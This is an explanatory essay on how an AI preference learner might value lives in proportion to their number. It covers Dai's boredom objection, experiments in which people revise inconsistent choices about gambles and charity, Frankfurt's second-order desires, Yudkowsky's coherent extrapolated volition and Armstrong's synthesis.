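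Aversion to catastrophes doesn't support scope insensitivity, however. Someone averse to catastrophes considers 500 deaths more than five times as bad as 100, while the survey answers suggest that people consider them hardly worse. A learner that finds both patterns in the same person can't explain them by assuming that each additional death generally concerns her less.

Another objection concerns whether the rescuer chooses fairly. A coin toss gives David the same chance as each of the five, but it saves three people on average instead of five. With 500 people on the other side, it saves 250.5 on average instead of 500. Parfit agrees that equal chances have some value. If a rescuer can save either of two strangers, she loses nothing by tossing a coin. But Parfit thinks the case for the coin is outweighed if one stranger will lose his life and the other an arm, and likewise if the choice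 is between David and the five. David is unlucky to be in the smaller group, but a coin toss would only transfer the bad luck to others.

An AI could give some weight to fair procedures and still value lives in proportion to their number. The two considerations would conflict in close cases, such as a choice between saving 50 people and saving 51 others. They would rarely conflict in a choice between saving 2,000 and saving 200,000, unless the AI gave fairness enormous weight.

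### Whether a caring person must value outcomes this way

The third premise moves from how good outcomes are to how a caring person should value them. Yudkowsky considers someone who thinks of rescue as a duty, which a person fulfills whether they save one life or the world. Someone who thinks in terms of virtue might admire a person who saves the world, but not six billion times as much as a person who saves one life. Yudkowsky replies that the man in the railway example who stops after saving one child has earned some credit, but that this hardly matters to the child he left behind.

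That example is convincing partly because the second rescue requires so little of the man. If every further rescue cost him a month's wages, many people would think he could stop at some point. For the same reason, a household may reasonably let its donations level off and keep most of its money, even if it thinks, perhaps correctly, that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000.

A preference learner needs to distinguish how much saving lives is worth from how much donors owe. If an AI has already received $10 million to spend on saving lives, a limit on what donors owe gives it no reason to save 100 people instead of 10,000. The limit is relevant when the AI is deciding how much of a household's income to give away, and the argument for proportional value doesn't remove it.

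### Boredom and scope insensitivity

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, challenged the argument in two posts, "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" and "Shut Up and Divide?". He later cited both in *Wei Dai's Shortform* as examples of times he had pointed out where Yudkowsky had not been careful enough.

In the earlier post, from 2009, Dai asks how much a reader would pay to see a typical film once and to see it 100 times, and how much to save one stranger and to save 100. Most people's answers will rise much less than a hundredfold in both cases. We call the first pattern boredom and the second scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky had described boredom as a gift from evolution that we should protect and scope insensitivity as an obvious error that we should correct, and Dai asks what justifies the difference.

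Yudkowsky sometimes describes scope insensitivity as the brain's failure to multiply by eight. Dai doubts this, because the brain multiplies by eight easily in other situations, and the insensitivity already appears when the number of victims rises from one to two. He thinks it is more likely an adaptation than a failed attempt at multiplication.

Dai's point may be true without settling what we should do. An adaptation can work as evolution shaped it and still lead a person away from her own aims, as a taste for sugar does for someone who wants to stay healthy. But the point undermines the idea that we can recognise the error just by noticing that the brain has got a sum wrong. We need some other reason to think the person was aiming at a total.

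Dai distinguishes between our feelings and our decisions, both of which flatten as the number of lives grows. Saving two people doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, and we don't act as if it were. Either can flatten without the other, and "shut up and multiply" urges people to make their decisions proportional whatever their feelings do. It would be absurd to apply this advice to films and watch one 100 times as if it weren't boring, because we value watching a film only for the enjoyment.

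Dai acknowledges that the comparison between films and lives starts to fail here. Some people say they value strangers' lives independently of how rescuing them feels, and some of those people also say they value lives in proportion to their number. Others say neither. Dai challenges the first group to give reasons that don't apply equally well to boredom. For example, if their evidence that strangers' lives are valuable is that it feels good to think of saving them, then by the same reasoning a well-made film is valuable apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

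The first premise of the argument passes this test. A viewer gets less from the hundredth viewing of a film than from the first, but the hundredth person saved benefits no less because 99 others were saved before. Saving 100 strangers is more like showing the film once to each of 100 people, where no one enjoys it less because the others have seen it. This answers only part of the challenge, because someone who doesn't value the benefits to strangers apart from her own feelings could agree that those benefits don't diminish and still see no reason to value lives in proportion to their number.

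Dai also considers what would happen if we could edit our feelings. A music lover who regrets that his favourite piece moves him less than it once did might choose to remove that boredom, as might a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. But a person who removed only some of her boredoms could end up repeating the one thing that never bored her. And a person who removed all her scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else she values to help strangers who care little about her. Dai guesses that after careful reflection we would keep some boredom and become more empathetic, but not so much that our concern became fully proportional. Evidence about what people accept after reflection would bear directly on this guess.

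### Multiplying or dividing

"Shut Up and Divide?" (2010) begins with Dai's lack of interest in the case of Amanda Knox, an American whom an Italian court convicted of murder in December 2009 and Italy's highest court acquitted in 2015. Many LessWrong readers thought the conviction was unjust. Dai realised that he had been applying Yudkowsky's method in reverse. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for one person by the population and arrived at an enormous concern for humanity. Dai had started from his limited concern for humanity and concluded that it would be crazy to care much about any random individual.

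Both men had noticed the same inconsistency and changed their feelings to remove it. Dai asks why our values should come from our response to one person's suffering and not from our equally human lack of response to the suffering of millions. He also asks whether we should choose neither response as our guide and keep our scope insensitivity, as we keep our boredom. Some of our values may be mistakes that come from never having thought them through, and he wonders whether we have lived with those mistakes so long that they have become an essential part of us.

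The two methods give very different values in the bird survey. Multiplying up from the smallest programme uses the earlier figure of 4 cents a bird. Dividing the $88 for 200,000 birds makes each bird worth 0.044 cents, and 2,000 birds worth 88 cents.

But both methods value birds in proportion to their number, so 200,000 birds are worth 100 times as much as 2,000. Under either method, an AI facing the earlier choice between a sure rescue of 2,000 birds and a 5% chance of saving 200,000 should take the gamble. The methods differ in how much a bird is worth compared with everything else a household could buy. If covering the ponds to save 2,000 birds costs a household $50, multiplying favours the rescue and dividing favours keeping the money. Dividing therefore challenges the claim that an AI should spend heavily on strangers, but it supports valuing lives in proportion to their number.

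There is some reason to trust people's response to a single victim more than their response to many. A person who pictures one drowning child understands fairly well what is at stake, while a person who reads about a million deaths clearly doesn't feel a million times as much. Yudkowsky suggests that even the grief we feel at funerals falls far short of what has been lost. But a vivid picture can also exaggerate the stakes. Someone who would pay $1,000 to save one child can't pay $8 trillion to save everyone alive, and she may reasonably decide that the $1,000 reflected the closeness of the child more than a price she would apply to everybody. The argument for proportional value doesn't determine what that price should be.

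### Cooperation instead of altruism

In an appendix to the post on boredom, Dai suggests that rationality requires cooperation but not altruism. He defines cooperation as the methods that people with different values can use to reach results that are better for all of them. Each person takes the others' welfare into account on condition that they do the same for her, whereas an altruist values it for its own sake. A reader replied that cooperation, done well, should be roughly linear in lives saved, although altruism that aims at good feelings usually isn't.

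Suppose six people who care nothing for one another set up a rescue service. They expect an accident that will strand five of them in one place and one in another, and nobody knows who will be alone. If the service tosses a coin, each member has a 50% chance of survival. If it always saves the larger group, each has a five-in-six chance, or about 83%. All six should therefore vote, out of self-interest, to save the larger group.

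Agreeing on the rule in advance also helps answer one of Taurek's arguments. He imagines the five asking David to pay his share of a rescue service that will save them and not him, which would be unfair. Parfit replies that the five should pay David's share. But if David signs up before anyone knows who will be stranded alone, he has a reason to pay it himself, because a rule of saving the larger group gives him the best chance of rescue too.

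A preference learner that serves many people could use this as a reason to value their lives in proportion to their number, without assuming that any of them cares about strangers. The result is only approximate, because people who know they live in remote places would vote for a different rule, and those with more bargaining power might demand extra protection. The argument also gives no weight to those who can't reciprocate, such as waterfowl and people who will live centuries from now.

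### Ordinary numbers and numbers without limit

Valuing lives in proportion over ordinary numbers is compatible with a ceiling on value. Let the value of saving n lives be

V(n) = K · (1 − e^(−n/K))

with K equal to a trillion. The function never exceeds the value of a trillion lives, but even for a rescue of all eight billion people alive today it falls only about 0.4% below a straight line. The examples of boats, drugs and diseases can't distinguish this function from one that rises for ever.

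Some of the reasons for proportional value apply however many people there are. The trillionth person has as much to lose as the first, and Yudkowsky states that a life adds the same value regardless of how many others exist. Someone who favours a ceiling on total value can't easily justify it to the people beyond it. But the ceiling lets her reject Yudkowsky's step-by-step argument from torture to dust specks, because once there are enough victims, multiplying their number by a googol adds too little harm to offset making the torture slightly milder.

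But there aren't a trillion people alive for an AI to save. Numbers that large almost always include people who will exist only if someone creates them or makes room for them, and the first premise doesn't clearly apply to them. A swimmer whom a rescuer leaves to drown loses the rest of his life, but when a couple decides not to have a child, there is no child who loses anything. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky calls it very contentious to value each life that space colonisation would create as if we were saving someone now.

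Others see little difference between creating a life and saving one. A commenter on "One Life Against the World" argued that creating a life in effect saves a person with a whole lifetime ahead of them. Yudkowsky was more hesitant in the same discussion. He thought the universe might be so large that everyone who could exist already does, in which case how well people live on average would be what matters. He therefore didn't endorse creating many people if it lowered the average standard of living, and he warned that the subject still confused him.

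The argument from individual chances stops applying at about the same point. It depends on people in danger preferring a better chance of survival, and people who may never exist have no such preference about being born. Letting value grow without limit also creates a problem with risk. Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defence of fanaticism* that ranking gambles by their expected value then favours a tiny chance of a large enough good over saving one life for certain.

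If an engineer makes an AI value lives in proportion to their number because that suits rescues of thousands of people, the engineer has also decided how the AI should value trillions of people who may never exist. The argument supports that decision much less strongly.

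## What people endorse when shown their own inconsistencies

Dai guessed that people would become more empathetic after careful reflection, but would still not value strangers in proportion to their number. Researchers can test such guesses by showing people that their choices conflict and letting them choose again. The *revision test*, as we can call it, treats a pattern of choices as a mistake if the person would change it once she understood it, and as a preference otherwise.

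Suppose a woman offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and later offers $88 to save 200,000. A researcher shows her both answers and points out that she offered about 90 times as much per bird for the smaller rescue. She might raise the second offer to $8,000 or cut the first to 88 cents. In either case a preference learner could treat the original pair as a mistake, but the value it should infer per bird would depend on which offer she changed. She might instead keep both offers because she thinks of them as contributions to a good cause, which would be some reason for the learner not to correct them.

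Respondents in the bird survey couldn't be shown their own inconsistencies, because each gave only one answer. Most experiments that do include this step involve gambles over money, where choices can be checked against exact principles from decision theory.

### What a revision can reveal

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it violates an axiom (a general rule that economists expect rational choices to satisfy) and the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding what the axiom and the choice imply. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the person's later choice is the better guide to what she wants, since she makes it with strictly more information. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, assume that reconsidered choices are closer to those a person would make with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning.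 Philosophers' theories of idealised preference are based on the same idea.

More information doesn't guarantee a better choice. Someone who learns that her answers conflict may change one because she thinks the researcher wants them to agree, or because she dislikes looking inconsistent, without getting any closer to what she wants. If researchers also give her arguments, she may be swayed by one because it was better written or because she read it last. If she is tired, she may leave a real mistake uncorrected. An hour of thinking may also give her a preference she didn't have before. In that case, her revised answer is sincere but doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

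### Arguments about Allais's problem

The early experiments mostly used a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and each gamble pays as follows:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

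Many people choose A over B, but D over C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they seem irrelevant to both choices. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under the *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they pick, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot prefer both A to B and D to C, whether their utility function is linear, logarithmic, bounded or anything else. Someone defending these choices can reply that drawing ticket 1 would hurt far more after turning down a certain million than after turning down an 11% chance of one.

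The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed the principle, first chose A and D himself, but later reversed his preference and wrote that he had corrected an error. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked whether other people would do the same. Their subjects chose, read arguments for and against their choices, and could then choose again, but few changed their minds. The study had only 29 subjects and used imaginary prizes, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

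Benjamin and colleagues describe a second experiment, in which people read the arguments before choosing in Allais's problem and in one by Daniel Ellsberg about unknown probabilities. In both problems, they rated the argument against the principle as more compelling. Yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the principle requires, so whether they accepted it there depends on whether we go by their ratings or their choices.

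Arguments can also lead people to violate the sure-thing principle. According to an earlier version of the Herweg paper (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024), Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's work with many more subjects and real money. After reading the arguments, subjects systematically violated the principle, which they hadn't done before. They may have been responding to how well someone had argued the case for regret, so their final choices alone don't show that reflection counts against the principle.

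MacCrimmon (1968) got the opposite result. He discussed several principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour each, and afterwards most of their choices agreed with the principles. Later researchers suspected that he had steered the executives without meaning to. In newer experiments, researchers therefore mostly confront people with their own choices instead of giving them arguments.

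### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. Each investment gave them specified chances of having various amounts to spend every year from age 65. The same two investments appeared in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a version with the probabilities already multiplied out. According to expected utility theory, the form shouldn't affect the choice.

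When a student's choices in two situations differed, the student saw both on screen and judged whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought their choices should match could say which one they preferred, or change their minds and either keep both choices or reverse both. About half of the reviews covered pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers merely because someone asks. Students with circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, were also invited to rank the options.

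Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students invited back repeated the procedure. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students made their choices agree in 46% of the reviews that showed a conflict, but changed only 1.9% of the choices that already agreed.

That comparison shows that people don't revise whenever someone prompts them. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, because the screen showed them a conflict in only one of the two cases. Hardly any students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit such a motive.

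Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. If students had only been removing inconsistencies from their answers, they could have settled on different choices in each session. Their initial choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2% of the time. So students moved slightly towards a stable set of preferences.

One kind of inconsistency persisted, in which students chose differently between the same two investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe amount. About 14% of possible cases were inconsistent both at the start and at the end. Some students may really care about what they have given up.

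The students who did revise said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the axioms, because they think deliberation helped these students understand their preferences. But a student who says her wants have changed may mean it literally. A preference learner could then follow her new choices from now on, without treating her old ones as errors or using the new ones to correct other people's choices.

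The study also bears on whether risk aversion itself is a mistake. The researchers fitted the choices with a standard family of utility functions in which one number, relative risk aversion, sets the curvature. Utility is linear at 0 and logarithmic at 1. Before reconsidering, a typical student was at about 0.67, where utility grows roughly as the cube root of income and doubling an income raises its utility by only 26%. The researchers found no evidence that reconsidering changed this number systematically, although their estimates were imprecise.

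Students nevertheless moved slightly towards the riskier investments. The researchers attribute this to a fall of about 70% in the random variation in people's answers. Most of the students tolerated enough risk to prefer the risky option in most questions, so their random errors tended to make them look cautious. With fewer errors, they chose the risky option more often, even though their preferences hadn't changed. This explanation depends on the statistical model, and someone who doubts the model could say that the students became less cautious. Either way, we have no evidence that reflection makes people value money in proportion to its amount.

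### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck added a step at the beginning. Before showing any gambles, they showed 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, general rules drawn with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. They then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, and they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They were paid according to one of their decisions, picked at random.

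People selected each of six standard axioms about 85% of the time. They selected the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C instead of A, only about 10% of the time, which suggests they weren't agreeing to everything. Wanting to follow an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't.

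The table shows what people did about the conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people made other changes.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from three options, pick it from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
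| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore changes in a part that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: keep your preference after mixing both gambles with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
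| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices of gambles, they usually kept the axiom and changed their choices. They usually dropped the rule instead if it was the opposite of an axiom. The same difference appears among people who selected both an axiom and its opposite, who changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19%. This suggests that the difference isn't just due to unusual confusion among people who selected an opposite rule.

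People left a third of the conflicts alone, and it is hard to interpret why. Fatigue may explain some of these cases. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting the rule choose, they left alone 33% of their first conflicts and 65% of their last ones.

Expected utility theory depends on the independence axiom, but the evidence that people endorse it is among the weakest for any axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again with 500 people online. Participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and they changed them just as often to fit its opposite, a rule that makes no sense. A preference learner that saw someone change her gambles to fit independence would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether she accepts it. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice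 as likely to change their gambles as to drop the axiom, while those who scored above average did both about equally often. This is not what we would expect if clearer thinking led people to accept independence, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret.

### Violations on purpose

Herweg and colleagues suspected that this design favoured the axioms. The sensible rules may have looked better next to absurd ones, and nothing in the experiment reminded people why they might want to break them. In 2022, they ran their own version with 349 people in Bonn and prizes of up to €60. They left out the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone review all the choices related to each axiom together, whether or not any conflicted with it.

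They also used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. One gamble offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. Another offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it is slightly worse, and dominance requires people to take the first. But the same random number between 1 and 100 decides both gambles, and for 20 of those numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 that way might knowingly take the second.

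The main analysis covers 948 cases, one for each of 237 people on each of four axioms. In 59% of cases, the person never violated the axiom. In about 25%, the person did, and the researchers thought the violation had a clear interpretation. They called it a mistake if the person eventually endorsed and followed the axiom, and intentional if the person eventually rejected the axiom and still violated it. By this standard, 70% of the clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes, a split that is the same in the 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper. Intentional violations were about 18% of all cases. When the researchers classified people rather than individual cases, more than half didn't fit any of their clear categories.

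The contrast with Ohio depends heavily on whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected an axiom and then violated it, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues imposed the same restriction on their own data, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom:

| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only people who first selected the axiom |
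|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

If we count the Ohio results roughly the same way, about 22% of the resolved conflicts were intentional, so the restriction explains much but not all of the gap. The on-screen format of the gambles probably doesn't explain the rest. Another 112 people in Bonn saw the gambles in the Ohio format, and between 71% and 87% of their clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. Nobody in that group violated dominance, because the format made it obvious which gamble was better. The remaining difference could come from the absurd rules in Ohio, the chance in Bonn to review several choices together, or the gambles themselves.

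Leaving out people who reject an axiom makes violations look more like mistakes than they are. Including them has a weakness too, because "intentional" is a strong word for some of the cases in Bonn. In about 70% of them, the person had declined the axiom at the start and never changed her mind. Someone who declines to let a rule choose for her may disagree with it, or she may just prefer to choose for herself. If she then clicks through the last stage without thinking, her violation is still counted as intentional.

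Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data and repeated the experiment with 451 people for the axiom of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the standard axioms. They also found that people treat violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

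Evidence on consistency may be scarce partly because the Ohio experiment recorded only seven conflicts between consistency and its opposite. Doubts about whether people endorse independence are harder to dismiss, because the large online sample also supports them. A preference learner could reasonably treat circular choices as errors in many settings, though perhaps not where people are trying to avoid regret. It has much less reason to assume that people who violate independence would want the learner to correct them.

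### Teaching people about victims

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) report the best-known experiments on correcting inconsistent concern for victims. They tested what happens when people learn about the tendency to give more to one identified person than to victims described by statistics. They point out that there is no correct price for a life, so the inconsistency alone doesn't tell us whether people give too much to the one or too little to the many.

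In the first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for an unrelated survey and could then give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read that food shortages affected millions of people in several African countries. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. It gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000.

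| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent by lowering what they gave to Rokia, which the previous section called dividing instead of multiplying. Small and colleagues conclude that insight in this case "seems to breed callousness".

The lesson may have hinted at the answer. It stated that people react *more* strongly to specific victims, which a reader could take to mean too strongly. In a second study, 99 people read either that wording or a version in which people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average gifts stayed between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups.

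The researchers also reduced gifts to Rokia without giving a lesson. In a third study, with 159 people, her story alone brought in $2.38 on average, the statistics alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43. This might be because her story made less of an impression next to the statistics, or because the statistics made any gift seem too small to matter. A fourth study, with 165 people, avoided the second possibility by having some people do arithmetic problems and others describe their feelings about words such as "baby" before they read the appeal. Those who had described feelings gave Rokia $2.34, and those who had done arithmetic gave her $1.19. The exercise had no significant effect on gifts in response to statistics.

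A learner that expects people to correct their scope insensitivity by caring more about large groups should take these results seriously, but they don't fully test whether people would make that correction. Each person gave only once, so nobody saw their own inconsistency or had a chance to undo it. The arithmetic exercise taught people nothing new about charity, so although it shows that a calculating frame of mind lowers gifts, it doesn't show that people endorse the lower amount. The experiments also didn't vary how many people a gift would help. A dollar does about as much good whether the appeal mentions one hungry child or several million hungry people, so someone who values lives in proportion to their number could give the same $1.30 in response to either.

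Careful thought doesn't always make people less generous. Small and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether to subsidise drugs for AIDS patients. When they had to do another mental task at the same time, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped all patients equally.

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues gave people a philosophical argument instead of a lesson about bias. The argument follows Peter Singer's comparison between a distant child in need and a nearby child drowning in a shallow pond, and adds an evolutionary explanation of why we favour the nearby one. It persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single child. The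 two experiments had different designs, so we can't compare them closely. However, people given the lesson learned that their giving was inconsistent and had to decide for themselves what to do about it, while people given Singer's argument read a reason to help distant strangers. If reflection can lower or raise people's gifts depending on what they read first, a preference learner can't assume that what people give after reflecting is what they wanted to give all along.

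### Consistency without proportion

Even if everyone accepted the axioms of expected utility on reflection, a learner still wouldn't know how they value large numbers of lives. The axioms tell people how to combine utilities with probabilities, but leave the utilities themselves open. Let U(p) be the expected utility of gamble p. If we mix p with a third gamble r, so that the person gets p with probability λ and r otherwise, the mixture is worth

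λ · U(p) + (1 − λ) · U(r)

Mixing q with r in the same way gives λ · U(q) + (1 − λ) · U(r). The last term is the same in both, so the mixture with p is better than the mixture with q exactly when p is better than q. This is the independence axiom, and it holds whether the utility of saving n lives is n, the logarithm of 1 + n, or a function with an upper bound.

In Yudkowsky's example, the choice is between saving 400 of 500 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving them all. Utility proportional to lives saved favours the gamble, and utility that levels off enough as more lives are saved favours the sure plan. Both satisfy every axiom in these experiments. Someone who takes the sure plan when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about lives lost can therefore become consistent by changing either choice.

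Researchers have tried to remove that kind of inconsistency by asking people to write down their reasons before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues report that when Miller and Fagley (1991) did this with plans described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, the difference in choices between the two descriptions disappeared. Sieck and Yates (1997) did much the same in three experiments and reduced the difference without eliminating it. Neither team analysed the reasons people gave, so we can't tell whether anyone became more consistent by deciding that lives should count in proportion to their number.

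The experiments on money also involve small stakes. Prizes went up to $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn, and the Cornell students chose between ordinary retirement incomes. In the family of utility functions that Benjamin and colleagues used, utility has a ceiling if relative risk aversion is above 1 and no ceiling if it is below 1, as it was for the typical student. Estimates for older Americans are higher. If a learner relied on these functions, a small change in its estimate of risk aversion could change its conclusion about whether people's utility is bounded, even though nobody in the study had considered a sum large enough for a ceiling to matter.

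A more direct test could borrow the Ohio method. Researchers would offer people the rule "If one plan gives everyone in danger a better chance of survival, choose that plan." As the previous section showed, a rescuer who follows this rule when everyone faces the same risk has to value lives in proportion to their number. People would then choose between rescues of various sizes, see where their choices broke the rule, and change whichever they liked. The researchers would also offer the opposite rule, to find out how many people revise their choices just to match whatever rule they are shown.

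The rescues would have to range from a few hundred people to many billions, because people might treat small and large rescues differently. The researchers would also need to make clear that many other people are safe. Otherwise, someone who values each life equally might still refuse to gamble with eight billion lives because she fears extinction. And they would have to ask about the largest numbers directly, because a person who selects the rule while thinking of a ferry accident may drop it when she considers a trillion people.

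## Preferences about preferences and idealised preferences

A preference learner can rarely show someone her inconsistencies and wait for her to revise them, and the revision experiments suggest that the result may depend on how the researcher asks. But people also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Suppose a donor gives $50 to save 10 lives and $55 to save 1,000. She says that she would like to care about each life equally, and that she never wants to be someone who would sacrifice her family for strangers. A learner could use these meta-preferences to decide which of her choices to correct.

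### Wanting to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about preferences the core of his account of persons. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order desires*, or desires about desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, the addict can meaningfully call the craving "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with the *wanton*, who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

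A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who would like to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want to take any. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a *volition* only if the person wants the first-order desire to move her to act. The donor may want to feel each death equally and still intend to give $55, or she may want equal concern to determine what she gives. Only the second wish is a volition, and only a volition would give the learner a reason to change the gift.

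Meta-preferences also differ from *reflective endorsement*, which means still accepting a choice or attitude after understanding it and the arguments against it. A teenager may want to stop caring about strangers because his friends find it childish, then drop the wish as soon as he thinks about it. Meta-preferences differ from moral beliefs too. The donor may believe that all lives matter equally and be glad that the belief hardly motivates her, because acting on it would take over her life. Someone who wishes she enjoyed opera has a meta-preference unrelated to morality.

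### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" more broadly than Frankfurt does, and says that Fred's volition is for box B because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

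For harder questions, the AI starts with a detailed model of a person's mind and predicts what she would want if she

- knew more, as Fred would if he could look inside the boxes;
- thought faster, and so noticed options that she would otherwise miss;
- were more the person she wishes she were;
- had grown up further together with other people, whose company and arguments would influence her.

Meta-preferences matter most when the AI predicts what someone would be like if they were closer to the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims that Steve is dangerous. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the killing out of his volition.

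The AI also judges how far to trust each prediction, using three measures. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now, *spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. The AI then looks for wishes that many people's predicted selves strongly share. It acts on these wishes and lets them change its procedure too, by asking what procedure people would want it to follow instead. If the predictions are too chaotic, it leaves the question open and either calls a programmer or shuts down.

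If the donor gave $55 because she never took in the number 1,000, knowing more may be enough to change her gift. But she may understand that she gave $5 a life in one case and 5.5 cents in the other, and still not know what to do. The AI then has to predict what she would want if she were the person she wishes she were, and she wishes both to care about everyone equally and to be loyal to her family. If it strengthens her equal concern first, she may come to see her loyalty as a bias and give it up. If it strengthens her loyalty first, she may apply equal concern only among strangers. Whether she would save her brother or two strangers could depend on which wish the AI strengthened first. Dai guessed that reflection would stop short of fully proportional concern, but that leaves open how far short.

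Yudkowsky wants the AI to count only the desires that a person would want it to count, but the donor wants it to count both of hers. He also suggests that our predicted selves should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. This doesn't settle the donor's conflict, because both of her wishes can be put as refusals. She refuses to sacrifice her family, and she can also refuse to let a thousand people die because she preferred one. The AI needs to know how she weighs these wishes against each other, and she has never decided. Yudkowsky soon doubted whether the starting procedure should give more power to prevention, because that might make the procedure too hard to improve.

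### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, proposes building a utility function from a person's current preferences. He looks for them in her mental models, the situations she pictures when she thinks about what might happen. Armstrong's *a theory of human values* counts any judgment within such a model as a basic preference, for example that one outcome is better than another or that some action was foolish. This avoids the earlier result by adding the assumption that we should count these judgments as preferences.

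The method works roughly as follows:

1. The learner collects the judgments that the person makes in ordinary situations, or would make in reply to a simple hypothetical question.
2. It gives each preference a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it.
3. Her meta-preferences raise or lower those weights.
4. Her preferences about the method itself, such as a wish for simple values, change how the learner combines the rest.
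5. The learner combines everything into one utility function.

Armstrong ignores what people would say in very abnormal conditions, because drugs or brain surgery could make someone endorse almost anything. He considers the conditions in Yudkowsky's proposal highly abnormal too. If the donor wishes her preferences were more like those of her extrapolated self, the learner counts that wish, but it doesn't otherwise use the extrapolated self's preferences.

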